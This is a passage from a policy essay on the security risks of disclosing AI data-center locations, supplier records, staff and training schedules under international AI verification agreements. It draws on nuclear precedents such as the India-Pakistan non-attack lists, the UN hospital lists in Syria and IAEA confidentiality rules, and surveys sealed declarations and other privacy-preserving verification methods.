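Without a checkpoint, it matters a great deal whether the attack comes on day 10 or day 80. With one, the delay is the same on both days. An attacker would therefore gain little from knowing exactly how far the training had got. (This assumes that the developer keeps copies somewhere else and that they are sound. If someone had quietly tampered with the training, the developer might have to go back to a much older copy.)

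A rival that fears one particular model would still learn its deadline for attacking from the schedule. Once the run is over and the developer has copied the finished model elsewhere, bombing the data center no longer delays that model.

Israel faced a deadline like this in 1981, when it bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad. The Israeli government said that the reactor would start operating within a few months and that bombing it later could spread radioactive fallout over the city. Iraq had not given Israel a timetable, and Israel said it had its own reliable sources. But the case shows that a deadline can lead a government to attack when it might otherwise have waited.

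Harris and Harris describe a similar danger for AI. They think China might notice that an American company was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then start sabotaging the company's work while finishing the model on its own. In that scenario, China could use an official notice of the decisive training run to decide when to begin.

The deadline may be less clear in practice. A checkpoint from day 80 could already be nearly as capable as the finished model, so an attack that late might not remove the danger the rival feared. Many developers also keep improving a model after the main training run, and a rival might not know which run to worry about.

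Training schedules go out of date sooner than supplier lists or staff names, though a long series of past training dates might help an attacker predict the next run. A supplier list can stay useful for years, because operators don't replace all their equipment every time they train a model. A researcher's name stays useful even longer, because an attacker who has identified her can usually find her again if she changes employers.

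### Ranking the four kinds of disclosure

The table ranks the four kinds of disclosure from most dangerous (1) to least dangerous for a large AI program whose main sites are visible from space and whose researchers publish. The attacker is a rival state with good intelligence.

| Disclosure | Marginal value | Lifespan | Difficulty of replacing what is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply dependencies | 2: records for a particular site are mostly private | 3: years, until the operator changes equipment or suppliers | 2: some parts have waiting lists of several years |
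| Key personnel | 3: many names are public, but roles and access often aren't | 1: a whole career | 1: nobody can replace a life, though a large program can recover |
| Training schedules | 1: outsiders can rarely tell when a site is training a model | 4: weeks or months | 4: checkpoints save most of the work |
| Locations | 4: a rival can find most large sites anyway | 2: as long as the building is in use | 3: rebuilding is slow, but other sites may take over some of the work |

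Adding up the ranks would be misleading. Locations rank last overall because disclosing them adds so little, even though a data center may stand for decades.

Detailed supplier records seem the most dangerous to disclose. They reveal a lot that a rival can't see from outside, they remain useful for years, and the damage could take just as long to repair. Staff lists come second, mainly because a mistake could get people killed, and no one can undo that. Training schedules come third because they quickly stop being useful, though they would probably rank above staff lists if only harm to the AI program counted.

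This order could change. In a crisis over one feared training run, the schedule would move to the top, because the rival would care much more about the next two months than the next ten years. The address of a hidden data center would rank far above that of a visible one. If a government moved its most advanced AI work into a small secret project, as some Americans have proposed, the names of the project's staff would be among the most dangerous things it could disclose, because they would be in much the same position as Iran's nuclear scientists.

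## Can disclosure make an attack less likely?

Secrecy can be dangerous too, because a rival that can't see what a program is doing may assume the worst and attack it. Disclosure could make that less likely by showing that the program is harmless, by helping rivals deter each other, or by identifying sites that both sides have promised not to attack.

A simplified rule makes it easier to compare these. Suppose state B attacks state A's AI program if

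p × s × L > C

Here p is how likely B thinks A's program is to give A a decisive advantage soon, and s is the chance that an attack would stop it. L is what B would lose if A got the advantage, and C is what B would lose by attacking, including through any retaliation. Disclosing sites or suppliers tends to raise s. To make an attack less likely, a disclosure therefore has to lower p by a larger factor than it raises s, or come with something that raises C.

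### Correcting a false alarm

Jason Ross Arnold describes a hypothetical false alarm in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. Washington activates its sabotage plans, and the conflict may escalate. If China had explained what the chips were for and let American experts check, Washington might not have activated those plans.

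The table shows p × s × L for two versions of B, one nervous and one calm. L is 100, C is 10, and A's disclosure doubles s from 0.4 to 0.8. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Nervous B (p starts at 30%) | Calm B (p starts at 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses nothing | 12: B attacks | 8: B holds back |
| Disclosure shows that the program is harmless (p falls to 5%) | 4: B holds back | 4: B holds back |
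| Disclosure shows that the program is ahead (p rises to 70%) | 56: B attacks | 56: B attacks |

If B is nervous, disclosure stops it from attacking a harmless program by mistake. B still attacks a program that is ahead, and disclosure makes that attack twice as likely to succeed. If B is calm, it wouldn't attack either program without disclosure, so disclosure doesn't help a harmless program and leads B to attack one that is ahead.

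Disclosure is therefore most useful when a rival is close to attacking because of a mistake. Rivals in that situation also trust each other least, so A would have to offer evidence that B could check for itself, which usually means revealing more.

A would prefer to disclose only good news, but B would then treat A's silence as bad news. In theory, every harmless state would therefore disclose, and only states with something to hide would stay silent. But fear of attack gives harmless states a reason to stay silent too, as it probably did in Iraq. A treaty could require the same disclosures every year whatever the news, but a state that had taken the lead would then have to disclose it.

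Governments may also disagree about whether a disclosure is reassuring. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that one country will necessarily gain a large lead, and estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country that fully automated its AI research could leap far ahead of its rivals. If the United States truthfully disclosed a six-month lead, a Chinese government that agreed with Wildeford and Delaney might relax, but one that agreed with Hendrycks and Khoja might conclude that it had very little time left to act.

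Good news can also be dangerous if it shows that a program is easy to destroy. For example, the satellite photographs that calmed American fears of a missile gap lowered p but raised s.

### Keeping rivals exposed to each other

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. They expect any state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If the rival knows this, it has less reason to start.

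*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this is already the default situation because large AI projects are so easy to damage. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

On this view, vulnerability to attack helps keep the peace. Hendrycks and his coauthors want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centers, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. Even a rumor that a state was fortifying its data centers could make a rival fear that the state had begun a bid for dominance. A government could easily start such a rumor by moving its AI chips into a bunker in response to the drone strikes of 2026.

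As part of MAIM, Hendrycks and his coauthors want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections and other kinds of transparency, so that an attacker could tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves customers. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty. Under MAIM, it is better for a rival to know which data centers train new models, because it can then leave the rest alone, although most security officials would want to hide that information.

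This is hard to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's security requirement that openness must not make attacking more attractive than keeping a deal. The two ideas are compatible only if A really does hold back, so that B sees little to fear and has little reason to use what it knows. A state that honestly disclosed a bid for dominance would invite sabotage, which is how MAIM is designed to work.

#### Building away from cities

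*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large AI data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. An attack would then be less likely to kill people in a city.

Building at remote sites also changes what a rival learns from a disclosure. A rival can more easily guess the purpose of a remote site that only trains AI models than that of a site that also runs a city's banking and email.

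Building a data center far from a city protects the neighbors, but it may make the data center itself less safe, because an attacker expects less outrage and perhaps less retaliation. In the table, when A discloses nothing, the calm B doesn't attack because it would gain 8 and lose 10. If moving the data center away from a city reduced that loss to 6, B would attack.

#### Are the signs reliable enough?

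MAIM depends on rivals being able to tell when a project has become dangerous. Arnold argues that the most visible signs (computing power, chips and data centers) are unreliable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised. Better algorithms were part of the explanation, and neither satellite images nor a list of data centers would have revealed them.

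If Arnold is right, the facts that are easiest to declare may help an attacker while doing little to reassure anyone. B could learn where all of A's data centers are and still miss a breakthrough in one of them. B could learn more about A's progress from information about its algorithms, but could also use that information to catch up. Arnold warns that monitoring a rival can come close to stealing its secrets.

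He also expects states to understate their progress to avoid sabotage. B would therefore have good reason to doubt A's most reassuring disclosures unless B could check them independently.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work well enough to deter anyone. A country could rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere, and it might respond to an attack by escalating. If an attack would probably fail even when the attacker had the data center's address, revealing the address is less dangerous. But the threat of an attack would also deter less, which weakens MAIM's reason for keeping programs exposed.

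Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its data centers and make it hard for a rival to judge how advanced its AI was or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacked clear agreement on what would provoke an attack. A country that chose this strategy would want to disclose as little as possible.

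#### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these criticisms in September 2025. They argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They say that in most projections, automated AI research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to notice and respond. They add that sabotage can be useful without stopping a program, because a state that must defend against it will have less to spend on research.

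Their most relevant argument for disclosure is that states won't accept verification without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage could provide. They want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other", with agreed inspections gradually replacing spying.

This reasonably answers the objection about speed but only partly answers Arnold, because having months to respond doesn't help much if nobody knows which signs to look for. Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that if a rival hardened its program and refused transparency despite escalating pressure, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But the rival might only be afraid of sabotage, and inferring belligerence from its behavior would be close to the mistake American officials made about Iraq.

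Threats sometimes persuade states to admit inspectors. Iraq gave them prompt access in late 2002, when it faced an invasion. Iran restricted their access after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. A threatened state has a reason to admit inspectors only while it believes that doing so might prevent an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but the Iranian case suggests that carrying out the threat can destroy the visibility that MAIM needs.

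### The lists India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan have a simpler arrangement. Each tells the other where its nuclear facilities are, and each promises not to attack them.

The idea came out of mutual threats. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plants. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, recounts that at an IAEA meeting in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would strike nuclear facilities in Mumbai if India attacked Pakistan's nuclear installations. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, write that India, in turn, worried about an attack by the F-16 fighters Pakistan had bought from the United States.

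In December 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and their governments signed a formal agreement on 31 December 1988. This gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's view that deterrence can lead to cooperation, because each side could already threaten the other's sites before they agreed to exchange lists.

The agreement has only three articles. According to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), neither country may undertake, encourage or take part in "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations, which include reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Each country must give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January and report any changes during the year.

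Neither country has to publish the lists or say what it does at each site, and the agreement doesn't provide for inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement, but India feared that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce inspections.

India and Pakistan first exchanged lists in 1992 and have done so every year since. The thirty-fifth exchange took place on 1 January 2026, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) describes diplomats handing over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi. The exchange went ahead even though the two countries had been fighting less than eight months earlier.

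#### What happened in 2025

India and Pakistan attacked each other from 7 to 10 May 2025. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other’s nuclear installations* reports that the agreement held during the fighting. There is no public evidence that either side deliberately attacked a listed site.

One incident came close. There were reports that India had hit Kirana Hills, an area near the Pakistani city of Sargodha with links to Pakistan's nuclear program, but India's air force denied targeting it. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, the retired head of India's armed forces, said that an Indian drone had come down there by accident. The drone was a Harop, which circles in search of a target and then dives into it. According to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026), it had been looking for military radars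 near Sargodha, found none and ran low on fuel. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) gives a more cautious version of his remarks, in which the drone "may have inadvertently hit" the site.

Chauhan had an obvious interest in calling it an accident, because an accident would not have broken the agreement, which prohibits only actions "aimed at" causing damage. Nobody outside the two governments knows for certain whether Kirana Hills is on Pakistan's list.

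India also attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted in the Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The institute added that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The strikes suggest that the promise did not protect everything connected with nuclear weapons.

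#### Did the lists prevent attacks?

Some critics have worried that the lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. Mehmood examined the agreement's design and concluded that it leaves neither country dangerously vulnerable. He also thinks it lets both armies spend less on defending their nuclear sites.

The lists may be safe partly because of what they omit. Toby Dalton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017), judged that India and Pakistan almost certainly leave out the places where they store and operate nuclear weapons. If so, either country could destroy everything on the other's list and still face nuclear retaliation.

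It is harder to say how much good the agreement does. Mehmood writes that it ended fears of such attacks, but this seems too strong, since he also cites a UN press release from May 1998, when Pakistan was threatening massive retaliation if anyone attacked its nuclear installations. Dalton thought that any stabilizing influence had disappeared long ago. Akhtar and Neog are more positive and argue that the agreement has lasted because it is so narrow, but they concede that outsiders can't tell whether the lists are complete.

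Fear of retaliation and radioactive fallout would probably have discouraged attacks on nuclear sites even without the lists. The lists may still help prevent mistakes, since pilots can't deliberately avoid a site they don't know about. The two hostile governments have exchanged coordinates 35 times, and neither is known to have used them for an attack.

### The hospital lists in Syria

The United Nations tried something similar for hospitals during Syria's civil war, with much worse results. Aid groups could give the UN's humanitarian office the coordinates of hospitals and clinics in opposition-held areas. The office passed them to Turkey, the American-led coalition and Russia, whose air force was fighting for the Syrian government. The law of war already protected hospitals, so the list was meant to prevent mistaken strikes and make it harder for an attacker to claim not to have known.

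In 2019, during a Syrian and Russian offensive in the northwest, bombs hit some of the hospitals on the list. In June, Mark Lowcock, the UN's humanitarian chief, told the Security Council that some aid groups now felt that sharing coordinates made them targets.

The New York Times later compiled a list of 182 protected sites from five aid groups' data. It found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them, about 15%, since April 2019. Sharing coordinates therefore failed to protect many hospitals, but these figures don't show whether it made attacks more likely. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the listed hospitals with similar ones that never shared their coordinates.

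The newspaper also obtained recordings of Russian pilots. In one, from May 2019, a ground controller reads out coordinates that match a hospital's location, and bombs hit the hospital minutes later. The recording is strong evidence that the pilot was attacking a chosen location, but it doesn't show whether the coordinates came from the UN, a drone or an informant. Hospitals had come under frequent attack since early in the war, so the attackers clearly had other ways of finding them.

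#### What the UN inquiry found

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set up a board of inquiry in 2019 and released a summary of its report in April 2020. The board examined a small number of attacks, not all of them on hospitals. It concluded that the Syrian government or its allies were "highly probable" to have carried out most of them, but did not name Russia. It also concluded that an armed opposition group had probably attacked a refugee camp.

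Syria did not give the board's members visas, so they couldn't visit the sites. The board also had no authority to decide who was legally responsible. Its published summary neither establishes nor rules out that anyone used the UN list to choose targets.

Russia left the arrangement in June 2020. It had complained of errors in the list, and the Times had found some too. Errors like these can give an attacker an excuse, and they are bad for everyone else.

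### What would decide it for data centers?

India, Pakistan and aid groups in Syria shared much the same kind of information, but in very different circumstances. The table compares these cases with a possible exchange of data-center lists between the United States and China.

| | India and Pakistan | Syrian hospitals | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the list | The rival government | Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition, through the UN | The rival government or an inspectorate |
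| Were both sides exposed? | Yes | No | Yes, but perhaps unequally |
| What an attacker stood to lose | Its own nuclear sites, and possibly a nuclear war | Mainly its reputation | Its own data centers, and possibly a wider war |
| Purpose of the list | To mark sites as off limits | To mark sites as off limits | To show that nobody is racing in secret |

The cases differ most in C, the cost of attacking. India knew that Pakistan could hit back at similar sites, but a Syrian hospital couldn't threaten anyone. Russia could also veto Security Council action against itself. Sending the coordinates through the UN did not help, because the UN passed them to Russia, whose air force was bombing the area, and the UN had no way to punish Russia.

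The two lists may have had little effect, however. India and Pakistan had not attacked each other's nuclear sites before they began exchanging coordinates, and Syria's hospitals were under attack before the UN shared their coordinates. Two cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that a list matters less than what the recipient already wanted to do.

The United States and China would be more like India and Pakistan in this respect, since both have nuclear weapons and valuable data centers. But one would be more exposed than the other if it depended much more on a few large sites. Retaliation would also be less certain after covert sabotage than after a missile strike, because the victim might not know whom to blame or even that an attack had happened. A promise not to attack would therefore need to cover cyberattacks explicitly, an addition Mehmood recommends for India and Pakistan.

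The Indian and Pakistani lists are less clearly a good model for reassurance about AI. They can leave out the most sensitive sites because they are meant to protect the sites they name. But a list meant to show that A has no secret AI project is useless if A can leave one out.

Under MAIM, states deter bids for dominance by threatening to attack them, so they can't also promise to spare every data center. They could promise to spare only those that provide ordinary services, such as email and banking. But A might then train a forbidden model in one of the protected data centers, so B would want to inspect them before agreeing.

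## How can an agreement reassure without handing over a target list?

In the fictional example, State B learned much more than it needed to from the five addresses. It wanted to find out whether State A had a sixth data center, and a trustworthy "no" would have been enough. Negotiators can try to give a rival the answer while holding back most of the facts behind it. There are several ways to do this, some of them decades old. They differ in what they keep from an attacker, and most make the answer harder to trust.

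### Who may read the file?

The simplest protection is to send the information to fewer people. The IAEA has the most developed rules for this, having handled governments' nuclear secrets for more than 60 years. Its 1965 safeguards rules, in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), forbid the agency to "publish or communicate to any State, organization or person" what it learns through safeguards, with some exceptions. The agency may give its Board of Governors, which represents member states, as much detail as the agency's work requires. The Board may publish summarized lists of what is under safeguards, but publishing anything more requires the consent of every state directly concerned.

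Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA contains nearly the same clause. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, quoted it and many related rules in a 20-page letter, which the agency published as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Under these rules, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Iran may keep its most sensitive design documents in the country, where inspectors can read them but not take them away. Agency staff must keep secrets even after they leave.

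The letter also describes how information gets out. Gharib Abadi wrote that more than 1,000 people from all the member states could open restricted reports on a website the agency runs for governments, including some who had left their countries' missions but still had accounts. He complained that the reports gave quantities of nuclear material to the gram and described how Iran built and operated its facilities. Iran had been making similar complaints since 2005, when it asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attack. Iran had another reason to want vaguer reports, because the details help other governments judge how close it is to a bomb.

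Rules like these protect against leaks and theft. If everyone follows them, outsiders learn nothing that would help them attack. The rules offer much less protection against a government that receives the information lawfully. Iran's agreement is with the agency, and its secrecy clause restricts the agency but not a member state that reads a report through its seat on the Board.

A government can also misuse a report without disclosing it, for example by using it to choose a target for its air force. Gharib Abadi argued that member states share the duty of confidentiality, but he could only ask the agency to remind them of it and investigate violations. He also proposed a confidentiality commission like the one at the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. A commission could investigate leaks and settle disputes, but it could not stop a government from bombing a site.

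An AI inspectorate could therefore protect the host better by telling members only whether A was within the limit and keeping the addresses confidential. Staffing it as broadly as UNMOVIC would make that easier to accept. But B would have to trust the inspectors without seeing the evidence, and governments that fear for their survival usually want to see it. B would want the evidence most while deciding whether to attack after a report that A had exceeded the limit.

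### What may inspectors see?

Managed access limits what the inspectors themselves learn. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access than basic safeguards do, lets a state request managed access to protect trade secrets or keep weapons know-how from spreading. A state can also request it to meet "physical protection requirements", the measures that guard a site against theft and sabotage.

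In a data center, the host might cover the security equipment and the controls for power and cooling while inspectors counted the chips. This would hide much of what an attacker needs to know about how to harm the site, but inspectors would still know its location. They also couldn't be sure what was behind the covers, a problem American officials recognized in 1958. Measuring the electricity that flows into a covered area would help, because a large group of AI chips needs a lot of power.

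AI data centers may suit managed access better than missile factories did. Harack and colleagues point out that someone walking past racks of AI chips learns little of value, while a glance at an advanced weapon can reveal a great deal. They want states to start keeping AI sites away from weapons and other sensitive equipment now, because moving either later would be slow and expensive. This separation protects the neighboring sites, not the data center itself, without making the agreement less reassuring to B. The plan fails if armed forces insist on keeping their own AI chips on military bases, because the chips that most worry a rival would then be where its inspectors are least likely to go.

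Some checks don't require a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways to confirm that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. It rates on-site inspections as invasive, and video inspections as relatively invasive but only during setup. It rates timing a chip's replies to distant servers as not invasive, and this method may reveal only the chip's general area. But the method is new, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to identify itself could fake the chip's location.

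### Reporting totals and reporting late

A state can also report how much it has without saying where it is. The United States and Russia did this under New START, which required each to report its total numbers of deployed warheads and launchers twice a year, along with more detailed data. Both countries stopped exchanging data in 2023. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) suggest that either could start publishing its totals again without waiting for the other. They think this would be fairly strong evidence that the country publishing them meant to stay within the old limits.

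For AI, a government might report how many advanced chips the country has, or how much computing its developers used for training that year. An attacker couldn't learn from a total where to strike or which site matters. But B could check very little of it. If A reports 2 million chips and really has 2.5 million, B would need sales records or its own spies to notice. A total is most useful when outsiders know roughly how many chips the world's factories have made, because every chip a state can account for leaves fewer for a secret project.

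Reporting late hides when an attack would do the most harm. If A announces a training run only after finishing it and copying the model, B can't use the announcement to decide when to bomb the data center. But B also learns about the run too late to object. A year's delay would have been tolerable for most Cold War weapons, but a report that late might be useless in a race where AI systems improve one another within months.

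Harack and colleagues suggest starting with a long delay and shortening it gradually as the two sides gain confidence. A few sites could also be exempt from some checks at first. They acknowledge that a delay could let a lie go unnoticed for a long time. Delay also doesn't protect facts that stay useful to saboteurs, such as addresses and the supplier records that ranked as the most dangerous disclosure.

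### How does a sealed declaration work?

A sealed declaration lets a state commit to a complete list while revealing only a few entries at a time. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, worked out how this could be done with North Korea. American negotiators wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear and missile sites before disarmament began. North Korea had reason to fear that if the talks collapsed, the United States would have a list of targets to bomb.

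The method relies on a hash function, a public mathematical procedure that turns any text into a short code, often 256 bits long. In practice, nobody can work backward from the code to the text or find a second text that produces the same code. It works like this:

1. The host writes an entry for each site, giving its coordinates, its purpose and what is there. It adds a long random number to each entry.
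2. It runs every entry through the hash function and hands over the codes, which reveal nothing by themselves.
3. When the time comes to open an entry, the host reveals the text. The rival runs it through the same function and checks that the codes match. If they do, the host hasn't changed the entry since it sealed the list.
4. Inspectors visit the site to find out whether the entry is true.

The random number stops the rival from guessing the entries. Philippe and colleagues drew a grid with points roughly a mile apart, and North Korea covers only about 151,200 of them. Without the random number, a computer could quickly hash a likely entry for each point and look for matches.

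They also combine the codes in pairs and keep combining the results until a single code represents the whole list. North Korean diplomats could bring that code to the talks on a piece of paper. Every point on the grid has a sealed entry, even if nothing is there, so the codes don't reveal how many sites exist. The host can also seal an entry in layers, opening the location first and the number of warheads only just before an inspection.

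The idea came from work on nuclear warheads. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) was meant to encourage states that were reluctant to declare their warheads to commit themselves early. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) added zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove a statement about its sealed data without opening it, such as that it has fewer warheads than a treaty allows.

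### What do you learn from opening a tenth of the list?

Suppose A seals a list of 40 data centers, and 5 of the entries are false because they understate the number of chips. B picks 4 entries at random, A opens them, and inspectors visit the sites. (Assume the inspectors always recognize a false entry.)

There are C(40,4) = 91,390 ways to choose 4 entries out of 40, and C(35,4) = 52,360 of them include only true entries. B's chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

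1 − C(35,4)/C(40,4) = 1 − 52,360/91,390 ≈ 43%

A has revealed only a tenth of its list. If B picks 4 new entries in each later round, both figures go up:

| Rounds | Share of the list exposed | Chance of catching at least one of 5 false entries | Chance of catching a single false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 43% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 69% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 85% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 94% | 40% |
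| 5 | 50% | 98% | 50% |

Three rounds are enough to catch widespread cheating most of the time. But if A has lied about only one site, B's chance of catching the lie is no better than the share of the list that A has opened. That is a serious weakness for AI, because B may be afraid of a single secret training run.

Entries have to be chosen at random. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to choose the order, starting with sites the Americans already know about. A host that did this could leave its false entries until last, and B would learn very little from the early rounds.

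Sealing is most valuable if relations break down. If A stops after one round, B has 4 addresses and the other 36 are still secret. Expelling the inspectors would therefore restore most of A's old security, as Coe and Vaynman's model assumes. But A can't take back the addresses it has revealed, and an attacker could wait to strike until further rounds had revealed more.

Patton and Podvig limit what a rival can learn by spacing out the rounds and opening only the less sensitive entries. In their example, a state promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of its 300 silos. It publishes the locations of all 300 and seals a list of 200 that are empty. Every six months, a random draw picks an entry from the sealed list, and the state opens that silo for commercial satellites to photograph. The random numbers could come from a Chilean university that uses earthquake signals, or from the EuroMillions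 lottery. After ten years, a rival would know of 20 empty silos. Ruling those out would raise its chance of picking a silo with a missile from 33% to 36%, which isn't much help.

Something similar might work for data centers that everyone can see. A could seal a list of the large sites that don't train its most advanced models, then let inspectors check one of them twice a year. This would keep B from learning directly which sites do the training. But removing a missile from a silo takes hours, and an operator can give chips new work much faster, so inspectors would need a trustworthy record of what the chips had done over the previous months.

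### What can't a seal do?

The largest data centers are visible from space, so sealing their addresses is pointless. For these sites, A would do better to seal the purpose, the number of chips or the suppliers.

Sealing the list also can't reveal a site that A left off, because a random draw can pick only sites on the list. Philippe and colleagues offer a partial solution. If the United States suspected a site in North Korea, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether that location was on its sealed list. If it was, inspectors would see it later. If it wasn't, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection.

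Letting a rival ask about specific sites only works if the rival already suspects the right place. The answers could also help an attacker, because every "yes" confirms that a suspected site is real. An agreement would probably have to limit how often each side could ask.

Hidden sites are a problem for every method discussed here. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls secret data centers the hardest challenge in checking limits on AI research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that current methods can find a large data center but may not work on one the size of a single rack. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates hiding data centers underwater, though it is unclear whether anyone could build ones big enough there to train the most advanced models.

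To find hidden sites, inspectors would probably have to compare the declared chips with sales records, which are dangerous to share. An inspectorate could make this comparison itself and share only the result. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility that a state could instead prove that its power grid supplies no hidden data centers, without revealing how the grid works. Nobody yet knows how to do this when either side might lie.

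### Can a rival check a computation without seeing it?

Even with a complete list of sites, B would still want to know what the chips were computing. The most ambitious proposals try to answer that question with machines that send the result out of the site without revealing the details.

In the version Harack and colleagues describe, equipment in A's data center makes sealed codes of the data and programs the chips there use, much like the codes for a sealed list. A later encrypts the real data and sends it to a second data center, preferably in a neutral country, that both sides have inspected and guard together. A program there checks whether the data matches the codes and whether the work obeyed the agreed rules. Both governments receive the verdict, and the machines delete the data. B doesn't need to learn what the model can do or how A trained it. If the checks happen after a delay,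 B doesn't need to know the training dates in advance either.

Either the AI chips themselves or separate devices could help make the record trustworthy. Some chips already have security features that can confirm which programs they run. Separate devices could record the traffic between chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests power meters and other sensors to show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Separate devices can be simple enough for both sides to examine, whereas nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

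In exchange, B has to trust machines instead of what its own inspectors see. The rules must also be ones that software can test, and the system works poorly with AI models that use the internet, because data can slip in and out.

A would also worry that B's tests could be used to spy on it. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that secretly checks whether a military model can recognize a certain kind of camouflage. A would insist on inspecting B's tests, but B would want to keep parts of them secret so that A couldn't train a model to pass. The shared data center would also be a tempting target for spies and perhaps for bombing. Harack and colleagues suggest building several in different countries and letting either side erase or even destroy the memory in an emergency.

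#### Hiding the building as well

Inspectors who install equipment in a data center learn its address. Harack and colleagues imagine avoiding this by putting small data centers inside shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the chips and close the container, and its owner would then move it to a secret location. Sensors inside would keep reporting whether anyone had opened it and whether the chips were being used within the rules.

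B might still find the container by setting off electromagnetic pulses or small earthquakes in a few different places and noting exactly when the sensors inside reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. A would have to bring the container back for another inspection whenever it wanted to replace a broken chip, so the container would need spare chips inside. Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative. It also seems better suited to running finished models than to training the largest ones, which needs far more chips in one place.

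### What could states use today?

| Method | How soon it could work |
|---|---|
| Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programs | Now |
| Secrecy rules, managed access, totals and delays | Now, with precedents from nuclear agreements |
| Sealed lists | The mathematics exists, and Patton and Podvig have outlined a field test |
| Recording devices added to existing chips | Months to two years for a first version, longer to install them widely |
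| Jointly trusted data center | Construction could begin now, but some security problems have no publicly known solution |
| New security features inside chips | Several years |

These estimates date from 2024 and 2025 and assume that governments make a serious effort. Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify rules about data-center computations but could after five years of such effort. Little in the 2026 literature contradicts this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates physical inspection as ready to use, though inspection takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

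The methods that are ready for AI are therefore mostly those that reveal more. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about an early agreement because physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. That helps verification, but an agreement signed in a hurry would send people into data centers with notebooks and cameras. A state that expects to need an agreement in 2030 has a good reason to fund the more private methods now.

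The 2025 proposals treat the host's security as a serious concern, but they focus mostly on theft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and calls for both sides to vet the monitoring devices carefully. It defines confidentiality mainly as preventing theft of models, data and code. A system could prevent all such theft and still give a rival the address of every data center. Harack and colleagues consider what an attacker could do with an address, but their main technical answer is the speculative container.

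### Could a state make disclosure matter less?

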